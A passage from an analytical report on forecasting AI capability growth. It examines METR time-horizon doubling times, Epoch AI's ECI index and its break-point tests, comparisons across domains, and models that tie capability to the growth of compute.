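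Lee notes that the next record, Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, was double the time horizon of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. So within half a year, pairs of neighbouring frontier models gave doubling times of both two months and six months, neither of which is worth projecting from. Fitting a line through all the models reduces the influence of any single point, but in a window of six or seven models the first and last still have a lot of influence.

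### How much the 2025 paper's forecast could move

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the long-run trend to a time horizon of one month, which they define as 167 hours of work, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The fit was not sensitive to the other choices they tried, including the strength of the regularisation, the weights on the tasks, and the use of weighted least squares, in which some models count more than others.

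Much of the three-year range comes from uncertainty in the slope. In the paper's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes in February 2025, and reaching a month of work would take 7.6 more doublings. At 207 days per doubling, that would happen in the middle of 2029. At 166 and 240 days, the ends of the confidence interval, it would happen in August 2028 and March 2030.

For distant dates, errors in the level of the trend line matter less than errors in its slope. If all of METR's time horizons were ten times too long, models would need another 3.3 doublings to reach any given task length. At 207 days per doubling, that would delay every forecast date by almost two years. The effect of an error in the slope grows with each doubling.

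The range doesn't account for whether the trend holds for real work or whether it changes in future, though Kwa and colleagues say both could affect the extrapolation. A change in the trend would have mattered almost immediately. At the 143-day doubling time that the paper gives for models from 2024, the same 7.6 doublings end in February 2028, before the published range begins. At TH1.1's 89 days, they end in January 2027. A range of dates can allow for many choices in the analysis and still miss, because all of them assume that one slope holds throughout.

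### The November 2026 figure

Kinniment and colleagues used the TH2 task suite to estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months, which they reported on 20 November 2026 in a post about publicly available models. Besides longer and more open-ended tasks, TH2 includes some that require judgment, and models did worse on the judgment tasks than on coding.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is an acceleration relative to some earlier estimates but not others. It implies growth nearly twice as fast as the seven-month estimate from March 2025. But it equals about 110 days, which is almost exactly the TH1 estimate for models since 2024 and slower than the TH1.1 estimate of 89 days for the same window. Someone who had used METR's latest short-window figure as a base rate in January would have to lengthen the doubling time after the November report.

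Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the headline figure was seven. Four months is close to METR's estimates for models since 2024, so a reader who takes it as the original rate will conclude that the rate has barely changed.

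These comparisons are rough because the task suite changed. The new tasks and software in TH1.1 altered recent doubling times by a factor of about 1.25, even though the suite overlapped heavily with TH1. If the move to TH2 had an effect of up to that size in either direction, the TH2 figure would be between 2.9 and 4.5 months on the older tasks. That range includes both January estimates for models since 2024 and the TH1.1 estimate for models since 2023, but it is well below seven months. The November figure is therefore decent evidence that recent growth has been faster than the long-run average, but poor evidence that growth sped up again during 2026.

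A cleaner comparison would use the same models on both suites, as METR did in January. If the old models' time horizons changed by similar factors on TH2, the new tasks would have changed the trend line's height but not its slope. If the weak models' horizons fell and the strong models' rose, part of the new slope would again come from the tasks. This comparison would be unreliable above 16 hours, the range for which METR needed longer tasks, because TH1.1 can't give reliable values there.

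### Windows chosen after seeing the data

Every start date in METR's table has some justification. Fitting the whole series uses the most data, GPT-4 came out in 2023, and a forecaster who expects the near future to resemble the recent past will prefer 2024. But METR and its readers had already seen the chart when they chose these dates.

The imaginary series has a constant doubling time of 207 days. Suppose an analyst splits its six years into four 18-month windows and reports only the fastest. On average, that window's slope will correspond to a doubling time of about 160 days. Trying every possible start date would produce an even shorter doubling time.

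But chance and selection would rarely produce an estimate of 89 days if the true doubling time were 207. In the same imaginary series, even with an 18-month window, a slope that steep is almost five standard errors above the true one, and it would still be more than two above if the models scattered twice as widely. The choice of window is therefore more likely to explain part of the gap than all of it. The recent figures probably also reflect some real change in pace, in the tasks or in both, though judging that properly requires the formal tests for a faster trend.

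A late start date is more convincing if the reason for choosing it comes from outside the chart. If AI companies had adopted a new training method at a known time, for example, an analyst could start the window then without first checking whether growth looked faster afterwards. METR's January update gives no such reason for starting in January 2024, which is just the beginning of a calendar year. A rule such as "always use the last three years" would also work, provided the analyst chose it in advance and kept to it even when the result became less interesting.

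Forecasters can also use different doubling times for different kinds of task. A commenter on *interpreting the metr time horizons post* reports that Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the 2025 paper, guessed that the doubling time on METR's tasks would be three to four months from then on, while capability on more realistic tasks would follow the long-term seven months. The commenter calculates that one step of a forecast, which requires 6.8 doublings, would take 23.8 months at the midpoint of the faster guess. At seven months per doubling, it would take about two years longer. Kwa's guess ties each rate to a type of task, which is better than choosing whichever window produces the preferred date.

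New models are the best test of a window chosen in hindsight, but forecasts from different windows take time to diverge. Starting from Opus 4.5, forecasts with doubling times of 89 and 196 days differ by only a factor of 1.4 after 80 days. It takes almost 11 months, until what would have been October 2026, for them to differ by a factor of four, which is roughly the ratio between the two ends of Opus 4.5's confidence interval.

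METR could not use TH1.1 to run the test for that long. Under the faster forecast, the best models would pass its 16-hour limit in April 2026, and under the slower one, around the beginning of October. By the time the two forecasts differed clearly, METR needed harder tasks to measure time horizons, and those tasks could also change the slope.

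## Growth rates on other measures of capability

METR's time horizons alone can't show whether a doubling time describes AI progress in general or only progress on METR's tasks. If it describes general progress, measures built from other tests should grow at a similar pace. Epoch AI's index combines dozens of benchmarks, and METR has also estimated time horizons from other groups' data, in areas as different as contest mathematics and self-driving.

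### How Epoch AI computes the ECI

Suppose one model scores 70% on an old exam and another scores 40% on a new one. These scores don't show which model is better. But if a third model took both exams, its results indicate how much harder the new exam is, so the first two models can be compared. The ECI does this for many models and benchmarks at once. It uses item response theory, a statistical framework from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

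In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Together they determine the expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

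Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI has since adopted a Bayesian version that produces a range of plausible values for each model. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, this improves the uncertainty estimates.

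The ECI calculation uses no release dates or information about computing power. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes the ECI as designed to reflect exponential growth, but nothing in the formula concerns growth. If models had stopped improving in 2024, the index would have been flat since then.

The index assumes that one number can describe a model, which is only roughly true. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore recalculates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in a single field, such as mathematics or software engineering, while keeping those benchmarks' difficulties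 and slopes the same. A model could have an ECI of 155 overall and 160 in mathematics. A company that concentrates on one field could show faster growth there than on the general index.

The choice of benchmarks also matters because companies can train their models to do well on particular ones, which makes the models look more capable than they are. Ho and colleagues say the newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because almost every model still scores close to zero on them.

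### What a point on the index means

Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. The predicted scores stay the same if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope, or if we add 100 to every capability and difficulty. Researchers therefore have to choose the zero point and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ho and colleagues gave a benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable because 150 is 15% more than 130.

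In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142 scored 78% on a mock mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. A version of GPT-5 nano with an ECI of 139 scored 8% on FrontierMath.

Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The formula implies only that ten more points multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, wherever the model starts. That factor is about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI.

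The same model of the scores would work equally well on a different scale. Suppose Epoch AI published e^C instead of C, and e^D instead of D. The formula would become

expected score = 1 / (1 + (e^D / e^C)^α)

and every predicted score would stay the same. But a capability that had risen in a straight line would now rise exponentially. The benchmark scores can't decide between the two descriptions, so it means little to say that the ECI grows "linearly" until someone ties its points to a quantity outside the index.

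Epoch AI estimates that frontier capability has grown by about 14 to 15 ECI points a year since 2024. Ho and colleagues estimated growth of 0.55 a year in their own units, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They scored the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. If Epoch AI uses that version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its anchor, the 0.84-unit difference equals 20 ECI points, and their growth rate converts to about 13 ECI points a year, with a range of 11 to 16.

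### Converting points into time horizons

Time horizons have a natural unit, so they are the obvious quantity to tie the index to. Ho and colleagues took the models whose time horizons METR had measured, fitted a line to about 60% of them and checked it on the rest. The result was

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula gives time horizons of 3.8 minutes for the original GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5, compared with METR's 5.4 and 138 minutes on TH1. It accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). Most single benchmarks predict the time horizon less accurately. Among the 18 with enough data, the median R² was 0.62, and for SWE-bench Verified it was negative, which is worse than guessing the average. This is surprising for a coding benchmark, since METR's tasks are mostly programming.

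At 0.55 units a year, time horizons would grow by a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, a year, which means a doubling time of 4.1 months. This matches a footnote in the paper, which gives about four months, but the main text gives around five. Five months is the slow end of the confidence interval, and the fast end is 3.4 months.

A simpler rule is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. Epoch AI says this was roughly true when it launched the index, and *The Most Important Charts* gives the same number for the 80% time horizon. At 14 to 15 points a year, the doubling time is 4 to 4.3 months, which is somewhat longer than METR's 3.6 months from November 2026 and much shorter than the original seven months.

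This calculation provides little independent confirmation of METR's recent growth rate because it is largely circular. Suppose METR's time horizons double three times a year while the same models gain 15 points a year on the ECI. Fitting a conversion to those models gives five ECI points per doubling. Dividing 15 by five then gives the same three doublings a year used to fit the conversion.

The strong correlation is some evidence for the conversion, which would have failed if models that do well on dozens of other benchmarks did badly on METR's tasks. But two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if they have little to do with each other. A harder test would be whether the index predicts which of several models from the same month has the longest time horizon.

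### How far the conversion stretches

The number of ECI points per doubling of time horizon varies a lot between pairs of models. The table combines Ho and colleagues' capability estimates, converted to ECI points, with time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 40 for o1, 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 for GPT-5.

| From | To | ECI points gained | Doublings of the time horizon | Points per doubling |
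|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-5 | 25 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | o1 | 16 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| o1 | GPT-5 | 9 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 | 10 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

Each doubling of the time horizon should take more points at longer horizons, because Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the intermediate model, the number of points per doubling does rise, from 3.6 to 5.6, but with o1 it falls. The rise may only reflect Claude models being better at software than their general scores suggest, which would lower the number for the first step and raise it for the second.

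The conversion also depends on the task suite. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to 5.3 ECI points on TH1 but 4.2 on TH1.1, although the models and their ECI scores were the same. At 14.5 points a year, the doubling time is 4.4 months on TH1 and 3.5 months on TH1.1. A forecaster who converts ECI growth into a doubling time therefore needs to state which METR suite the conversion comes from, and a conversion based on METR's older tasks may not hold for TH2.

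These differences grow with the distance extrapolated. A model 20 points above GPT-5 would have a time horizon of 42 hours at 5.6 points per doubling, but 168 hours at 3.6. Ho and colleagues extrapolate to October 2028, when their trend reaches about 4.4 units. They convert this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30. Putting 4.4 into their formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of work around the clock or 48 weeks of 40 hours, and neither matches the published 17. The published figure is about nine doublings beyond GPT-5, in a range that contains none of the measured time horizons used to fit the formula.

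People use the conversion most often for long time horizons, where it is hardest to check. *The Most Important Charts* describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, the founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that the most powerful available models have a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours. Todd based his estimate on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, so it also depends on how AECI points translate into time horizons. METR doesn't trust values above 16 hours on TH1.1, so that suite can't be used to confirm or refute his estimate.

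An index is appealing because it has no maximum and because new benchmarks can extend it when old ones become too easy. Kinniment and colleagues also model an index, the MCI, alongside the time horizons in METR's November report.

### Time horizons for other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) tested whether the growth rate depends on the tasks by applying METR's method to different tasks from nine benchmarks. METR combined published scores with measured or estimated human completion times, without running new experiments. It then fitted the same kind of logistic curve, adding an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

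| Kind of work | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | not comparable | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | not meaningful | none |

Models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use than for software, but they were growing at a similar pace, with computer use about two years behind. Clumsy tools may explain part of the gap. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A forecaster could reasonably use one growth rate for both kinds of work but would need different starting points.

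Self-driving doesn't fit this pattern. Its doubling time of 20 months means growth of 1.5x a year, compared with 16x for the contest mathematics benchmark, which doubled about every three months. Tesla's data was also the only data in the study that came from real use rather than a benchmark, and it showed the slowest trend. This suggests that capability may grow more slowly in real use than on benchmarks, but the data covers one product from one company, and METR had to use an entirely different method to analyse it.

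METR found no area in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. However, it points out that people may create benchmarks mainly for skills that are about to improve, and that companies can easily train models on tasks that are cheap to run and score. The study covers almost none of the skills required for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

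### How a benchmark can change the growth rate

Even within the areas METR covered, part of the growth rate comes from the benchmark, through b, the drop in log-odds per doubling of task length. If b is the same for successive models, then

doublings per year = yearly rise in log-odds / b

Suppose models improve enough each year to raise their log-odds of success by 1.5 on tasks of any given length. If b is 0.6, roughly the average on METR's own tasks in the study, the time horizon doubles 2.5 times a year, or every 4.8 months. If b is 0.25, the same improvement doubles it six times a year, or every two months, because task length has less effect on difficulty.

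A time horizon means little when task length barely affects difficulty. On the Video-MME benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline puts its 50% point beyond 1,000 minutes, but only because questions about longer videos aren't much harder. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if b, which measures how strongly success depends on task length, was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. The price of a job was no better as a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, which consists of paid freelance programming work, o1's success had no significant relationship to how much the client paid.

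For benchmarks with only an overall score per model, METR couldn't estimate b, which measures how steeply difficulty rises with task length, so it assumed b was 0.6. This can distort the doubling time. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the true b is much higher. When METR ignored the detailed results and assumed 0.6, growth looked faster than it did with the full data. The doubling times of two to six months are therefore rough, and the differences between benchmarks partly reflect differences in b.

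### Perplexity, a measure with a different history

Models can also improve a lot while another measure barely changes. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a common measure for base models, which have been pretrained on large amounts of text but not trained further. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's published figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, but improve sharply from GPT-5.3 onward.

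Between those two models, METR's 50% time horizon went from about four minutes to about six hours, or 6.5 doublings. Perplexity reflected almost none of this gain because it leaves out later training, including the reinforcement learning that made models better at long tasks. It also depends on the test data and on how a model splits text into pieces, which makes different companies' models hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact. Zvi doubts that it is, though OpenAI admits it had little text to test on.

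Finished models have improved at similar rates on several measures of software, mathematics and science questions, with doubling times mostly between three and five months since 2024. However, these measures overlap, because the ECI conversion relies on METR's time horizons and METR's study of other domains took many of its scores from Epoch AI. Their agreement supports a fast growth rate only for tasks that a computer can mark. Self-driving has improved slowly, which is a reason not to assume a fast rate for AI in general.

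## Testing whether the growth rate has changed

Doubling times are shorter when fitted to recent data than to earlier data, but a short fitting window can make steady growth look faster by chance. A forecaster who prefers the recent rate therefore needs evidence that the growth rate changed around 2024. The trend in ECI scores, or in time horizons plotted on a logarithmic scale, could have several shapes, and each calls for a different forecast.

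| Shape | What happened | Rate to project |
|---|---|---|
| One line | The rate never changed | The average over the whole series |
| Two lines with a break | The rate changed once and then held steady | The rate since the break |
| A one-off jump | Capability rose suddenly, then grew at the old rate | The old rate, from a higher starting level |
| A curve | The rate keeps changing | No constant rate |

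A jump and a steeper line can also occur together, which makes them harder to tell apart.

### How a jump can pass for faster growth

Suppose an index gains six points a year and a new frontier model comes out every three months. A new training method then adds five points to every later model, once, and growth continues at six points a year. An analyst who starts the window at the last model before the jump and fits a straight line gets these results:

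| Models since the jump | Fitted growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26 points |
| 2 | 16 points |
| 4 | 10 points |
| 8 | 7.3 points |

Six months after the jump, the growth rate seems to have nearly tripled. After two years, the fitted rate is still 22% too high. Starting the window just after the jump would solve the problem, but the analyst would have to know when the jump happened and would have very few AI models left to fit a trend to.

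The result also depends on whether the two fitted lines must meet at the break. If they must, the fit can't include a jump, so a jump in the data will appear as a steeper second line or a break placed too early.

### The April 2024 break in the ECI

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses two connected lines. It covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of them frontier models. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible break dates and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. Growth was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The later rate is 1.85 times the earlier one, roughly the 90% speedup in Epoch AI's summary.

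Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit proves nothing by itself. The usual remedy is to charge for the extra flexibility, as in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n × ln(sum of squared misses / n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of models and k is the number of values the analyst fits, which is two for a single line and four for two connected lines, including the break date. With 17 models, each extra value adds 2.8 points to the BIC, and a lower BIC is better. The break reduces the squared misses by about 40%, enough to lower the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0 despite the two extra values. Epoch AI converts the difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the data are 5.7 times as likely with the break as without it.

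A Bayes factor of 5.7 is moderate evidence for a break. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post that runs a similar test on time horizons, objects that the BIC is arbitrary and would rather start from explicit prior odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a single line. With those prior odds, the same Bayes factor gives odds of 1.4 to 1 in favour of a break, or a probability of 59%. Starting from even odds would give 85%.

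Epoch AI also resampled its data 2,000 times, and the model with a break had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples. The 90% confidence intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date. The direction of the change is therefore much better established than its size or date. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and it did not compare the model with a break to a smooth curve.

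The break date is just as uncertain in METR's data. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the models and refitted the lines. Half of the resulting break dates fell between February and May 2024, but the middle 90% extended back to January 2023. Epoch AI puts the break in METR's series in October 2024, with a speedup of only 40%.

### Which curve predicts best

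Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more demanding test, because it judges each curve by how well it predicts models that it hasn't seen. The study uses four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on TH1.1
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems

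Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each. On the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line means a constant doubling time.

| Curve | Growth rate |
|---|---|
| Single line | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | Constant, with one break if the data support it |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but more and more slowly |
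| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises, with an adjustable exponent |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Reasoning models work through a problem in a written "chain of thought" before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted the curves to the early models only and recorded how far off their predictions were for the later ones. It then added one more model to the early group and repeated the process. Its main criterion, chosen in advance, was the error over the following six months. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One was to draw a line between successive records and compare the curves day by day, so that a year with many releases didn't count for more than a year with few.

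Three of the four measures (all except WeirdML) showed strong evidence of a speedup rather than a single line from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across those three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their capability grew about two to three times as fast as that of other models. These conclusions held in all four versions of the data.

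WeirdML showed no speedup, and a single line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. But the series includes only about a year of models that predate reasoning models, so the test could easily miss a change in the growth rate. Steady growth can also still be fast. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a language model's estimates of how long the tasks would take people, finds that one curve with a doubling time of about five months fits well from June 2023 to February 2026.

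Epoch AI is cautious about how far the speedup extends. The measures that show it largely test programming and mathematics, two areas where work is easy to check and that companies have deliberately targeted. The label "reasoning" is also loose, because companies began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer within the same few months. The study can't separate the effects of these two changes.

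The study's most important limitation for a forecaster is that several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the separate lines, so it doesn't identify a precise growth rate. Six months is too short to distinguish them. If one index gains 14 points every year and another starts at the same rate but speeds up by three points a year each year, they are only 0.4 points apart after six months, far less than the uncertainty in any model's score, but 37.5 points apart after five years.

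The separate lines also benefit from hindsight. They predict well if you know that the next model will be a reasoning model, but nobody fitting curves in early 2024 had that category. The winning curve describes a past break well but does not help predict the next one.

### Whether the change began with reasoning models

Epoch AI later refitted the separate lines to ECI data from 1 September 2026. The reasoning frontier had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the non-reasoning frontier between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. When the first reasoning models appeared, their line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

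By June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the older line would have been, and the jump accounts for only 4.7 of those points.

The jump may explain an oddity in the break dates, though. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggests chain of thought as the cause but raises the problem that the break came around February or March 2024, more than six months before o1-preview. If we extend Epoch AI's two ECI lines backwards, they cross in early February 2024. So a fit that forces the lines to meet will tend to put the break too early, even if the real change came with the first reasoning models in September.

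However, the same data suggest that growth sped up before then. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later, so the non-reasoning frontier hardly moved. Over the following year it rose 11 points, to 137.6 with GPT-4.5. The average of six points a year combines a flat year with a fast one. Reasoning models improved only about 1.3 times as quickly as non-reasoning models did in the fast year.

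The flat year could be a measurement error, because GPT-4's score is uncertain (its 90% interval runs from 121 to 130). If the flat year was real, companies may have been using the new training methods before their models showed a chain of thought. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was so good at software engineering that people suspected it had been trained with reinforcement learning.

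The choice of benchmarks could also exaggerate the break. If the harder benchmarks in the ECI depend more on multi-step reasoning than the easier ones, models trained for such reasoning will gain more points at the top of the scale. Recalculating the index with benchmarks that depend equally on multi-step reasoning would help test this. A smaller break in that version wouldn't show that the original index was wrong, because harder work may require more reasoning.

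### The case for a temporary speedup

Some forecasters treat the rate since 2024 as the new base rate. Others think it comes from a one-time opportunity to scale up reinforcement learning.

The argument depends on how little computing power companies used to devote to reinforcement learning. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of computing power to train a model, including one unit for reinforcement learning. Making the reinforcement learning 100 times larger raises the total to 1,099, an increase of 10%. Making it 100 times larger again raises the total to almost 11,000, about ten times the previous total. Reinforcement learning then takes up about 90% of the total and can't grow much faster than the total does.

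Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that companies had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by about a million. If the first scale-up caused the faster growth, progress should slow to roughly the old rate, which companies achieved mainly by increasing the whole training budget.

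On this view, the period since 2024 is a jump spread over two or three years. While the jump lasts, no test on capability data alone can distinguish it from a permanent change in the growth rate. The forecaster who put the growth of time horizons at 10x a year expects it to slow in 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027. Time horizons would still stay about ten times as long as under the old trend, because two years at 3.5 months per doubling produce 3.4 more doublings than two years at seven months. Someone who expects the slowdown should therefore project the old rate from today's level rather than return to the old trend line.

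The argument is sound for reinforcement learning but less convincing for overall growth. Companies can find other improvements, as they did when they turned to reinforcement learning, and nobody has shown that the growth since 2024 came mostly from reinforcement learning.

The most direct evidence would be the share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning. If growth slowed soon after that share levelled off, the speedup would probably have been temporary. If growth stayed fast for a year or more after the share levelled off, the new rate would look much more durable. Companies publish little about this share, so outsiders have to rely mainly on the capability trend.

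Detecting a change in the growth rate takes time. Epoch AI publishes a 90% prediction interval for the next record ECI score, and its lower end is three to four points below the trend line. If growth had returned to six points a year in June 2026, a typical new record would not have fallen below the interval until late November.

### The evidence from 2026

The models of early 2026 allow a rough version of this test. A line through the nine reasoning models that set ECI records up to December 2025 rises 13.1 points a year. The table extends this line to the next four record-setting models and shows the scores expected if growth had returned to the slower rate in December.

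| Model | Faster rate continues | Slower rate returns | Actual ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February | 156.2 | 155.2 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March | 157.2 | 155.7 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April | 159.0 | 156.6 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5, June | 160.7 | 157.4 | 162.5 |

All four scores match or exceed the faster forecast. A forecaster in December 2025 would have had slightly different scores, because Epoch AI recalculates the index as it adds results, but this is unlikely to close a five-point gap. Growth clearly hadn't slowed by mid-2026 and may have sped up a little.

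OpenAI's internal version of the ECI also shows fast growth. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article about the company's data, reports growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 14 since late 2024. Most of the difference probably comes from the time windows, since a line through Epoch AI's own record scores from GPT-5 in August 2025 onward rises by 16.7 points a year.

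Results on METR's tasks are similar. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. This is almost the same as the 3.5-month doubling time that the forecaster on LessWrong expected to lengthen, although the task suites differ.

The question of a jump came up again in spring 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the model represented about six months of progress on the AECI in two months. But outside estimates converted its score to about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, close to the trend for the whole industry. Anthropic had been behind on that scale, so it may just have caught up. Todd also suspects an unusually large increase in training compute, which would bring later progress forward without changing the long-run rate. He notes that a single model should hardly affect the fitted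 trend.

Data on more models has since weakened the case for a one-time jump at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the company's public models could fit a jump at Mythos with the same growth rate before and after. But he argues that METR's data on unreleased models doesn't fit this pattern, because those models continue to improve faster than the old trend.

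The use of AI in AI research makes it harder to test the view that the faster growth is temporary. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speedup to the company's use of AI in its own research, though with much uncertainty. If METR is right, gains from reinforcement learning could already be shrinking without slowing overall growth, because AI assistance would be making up the difference.

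## What drives the growth rate

A past growth rate is a good guide to the future only while its causes last. Two important causes of growth in AI capability are growth in computing power and the increasing use of AI in AI research. Growth in computing power may slow before 2030, which would lengthen capability doubling times. AI assistance would shorten them if it keeps improving, and it may already have done so at Anthropic.

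### Why compute could set the pace

Time horizons and compute have both grown exponentially since 2019. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) argues that under certain assumptions the two growth rates must be proportional, so if compute grew half as fast, time horizons would too.

They start with an equation for the time horizon:

time horizon = F(A × C)

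C is the compute used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations, and A is the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, a training run produces a model that would previously have taken twice the compute. The product A × C is the model's effective compute, and F can be any smooth function of it.

Another equation, which they borrow from the economics of innovation, describes how fast algorithms improve:

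yearly change in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is the compute that goes into experiments. A higher λ means that extra experiments help more, and a higher β means that good ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise this fraction, but the better algorithms that result lower it again, because the easy ideas are gone. The growth rate settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast:

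growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

In this model, algorithms keep improving exponentially only if companies put exponentially more compute into experiments. With a fixed compute budget, progress would keep slowing. A slowdown in compute growth would therefore also slow algorithmic progress, though many forecasters treat compute and algorithms as separate causes of AI progress.

If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total compute, the equations combine into

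growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total compute

where γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Each doubling of compute should therefore produce about 0.89 doublings of the time horizon. In OpenAI's historical data the two grew at nearly the same rate, so the figure is about right.

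The forecast requires γ to stay constant as models get larger. This was tested on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members have much the same algorithms but very different amounts of training compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for how well each model's size matched its amount of training data.

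That is a good fit over roughly a ten-thousandfold range of compute, but it comes from only two families, and most of the time horizons were converted from other benchmarks rather than measured directly. The line flattens slightly at the top, and the paper does not describe the evidence as decisive.

### The seven-year delay

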